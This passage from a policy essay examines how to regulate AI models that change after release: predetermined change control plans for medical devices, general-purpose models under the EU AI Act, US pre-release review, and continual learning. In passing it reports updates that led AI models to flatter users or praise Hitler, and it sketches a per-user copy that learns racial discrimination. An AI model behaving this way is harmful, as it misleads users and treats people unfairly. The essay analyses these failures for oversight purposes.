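Medical devices remain under the older device law in the meantime. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to that law, and Parliament was still considering amendments in late August 2026, when Freyer and colleagues completed their analysis.

### What limits set in advance can and can't do

The main argument for these plans is speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts surged within weeks, too fast for a new submission to help much.

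Recalibrating a risk score suits such a plan well because it changes only two numbers. A manufacturer could get permission to raise or lower everyone's log-odds by up to 1 whenever predictions and outcomes differ by more than 3 percentage points on average. If a larger shift were needed, the update would stop and staff would investigate.

Freyer and colleagues object that plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate, and that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative devices. They argue that a plan can't accommodate open-ended adaptation, as in diagnostic models that learn continuously from new data or agents that consult a database whose contents change. They add that in the United States, how flexible a plan can be depends on what the regulator will accept.

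This objection is partly right. A manufacturer has to foresee the correction, but not the event that makes it necessary. For example, a manufacturer could have written a plan for a sudden change in how common an illness is without predicting COVID-19. But if the new disease has different signs, the model may need new inputs or a new definition of the right answer, and a plan for adjusting two numbers won't help.

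A plan also depends on accurate measurements. When treatment prevents cases, recalibrating on the outcomes wrongly lowers the score, and a limit of 1 on the shift in log-odds would block this mistake only if the treatment had a large effect. If treatment halved a 40% risk, the log-odds would shift by −0.98, so the update would go through and doctors would see a 20% risk for patients whose risk without treatment was still 40%.

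The problem is worse for behaviour that nobody has decided to measure. If OpenAI had written such a plan for GPT-4o, it would presumably have based the pass marks on its existing release tests, which did not cover flattery. The plan would have made the release more orderly but would not have prevented it.

Still, a plan requires the manufacturer to test each updated version before release. This matters because, as Bakman and colleagues proved, tests of a model's answers before an update can't establish that its good behaviour will survive the update.

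### General-purpose models

The FDA can set limits in advance because a device has an intended use. An intensive-care alarm has two or three measures that matter, but a chatbot has no comparable list. The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately. Providers don't need approval to release these models, so they don't need it to update them either. Providers do have to keep their technical documentation up to date, and those with the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks.

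A general-purpose model can become part of a high-risk system when another company gives it a medical purpose. That company then takes on the provider's duties. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that the original developer may retrain the model, which can change its clinical behaviour without any action by the company or the hospital. The developer is supposed to supply the necessary documentation, but the company may be unable to force it to. Khan and Saeed advise buyers to make supplying it a term of the contract.

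A company can also build on a fixed version of the model, which it can test once and rely on. This works only while the developer keeps that version available. OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o from its API in February 2026.

American policy concentrates on the period before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instructs national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and to design a voluntary framework for unreleased models (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Under that framework, the government can get access to a leading model up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026).

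Commentators disagree about how voluntary the framework is. Just Security notes that the order disclaims mandatory licensing, and argues that courts would stop a permit scheme that no statute authorizes. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Events support the second view, since within weeks the government had shaped the terms of access to two of the most powerful models. It had used export controls, an existing legal power, to force Anthropic's models offline. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

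A review before release suits a model that changes a few times a year. At the five-hour pace of Cursor's Composer, a developer could produce 144 versions in the 30 days a review might last. Composer may not be powerful enough for the framework to cover it, but the same updating method would work on a model that is. If the government reviewed each version for 30 days, one after another, the developer could release only 12 a year.

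The seriousness of the mismatch depends on the purpose of the review. A few hours of retraining are unlikely to make a harmless model good at hacking, so a test of the first version may remain informative for some time. But small gains could add up over hundreds of updates. Like the FDA, the government could compare later versions with the one it reviewed and start a new review when the difference exceeds a set margin. It is unknown whether the framework includes anything like this. The administration reportedly completed it in early August without publishing it, and was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

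A test of hacking ability would also miss most of the failures that updates have caused. It probably would not have detected GPT-4o flattering users, Grok praising Hitler, or Claude repeatedly losing its earlier reasoning.

Regulation becomes harder still when a model learns separately for each user. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, observes that both the AI Act and California's SB 53 identify some of the models they regulate by the computing power used in training. Training compute becomes a poor guide to what a model can do if the model gains abilities in use. Audits before release become less useful for the same reason. Laws that regulate the developer's conduct instead of the model also become less effective, because important changes may happen after the developer has finished its work.

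It also becomes unclear who is liable. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that successfully trains its model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and could hardly have detected it, while the developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model. With central updates, the same organisation usually has both the expertise and the control, which makes it much easier to hold someone responsible.

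Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might monitor models continuously, examine individual users' versions, or regulate how developers allow their models to change. The last option is closest to the FDA's plans. For example, a developer might let each copy learn its user's file names and writing style but not change which requests it refuses. The experiments on harmless training data showed that developers can't yet reliably keep these two kinds of change separate in a model's weights. Checking each copy wouldn't depend on that separation, but it would require someone to inspect what the copy had learned from its user's private conversations.
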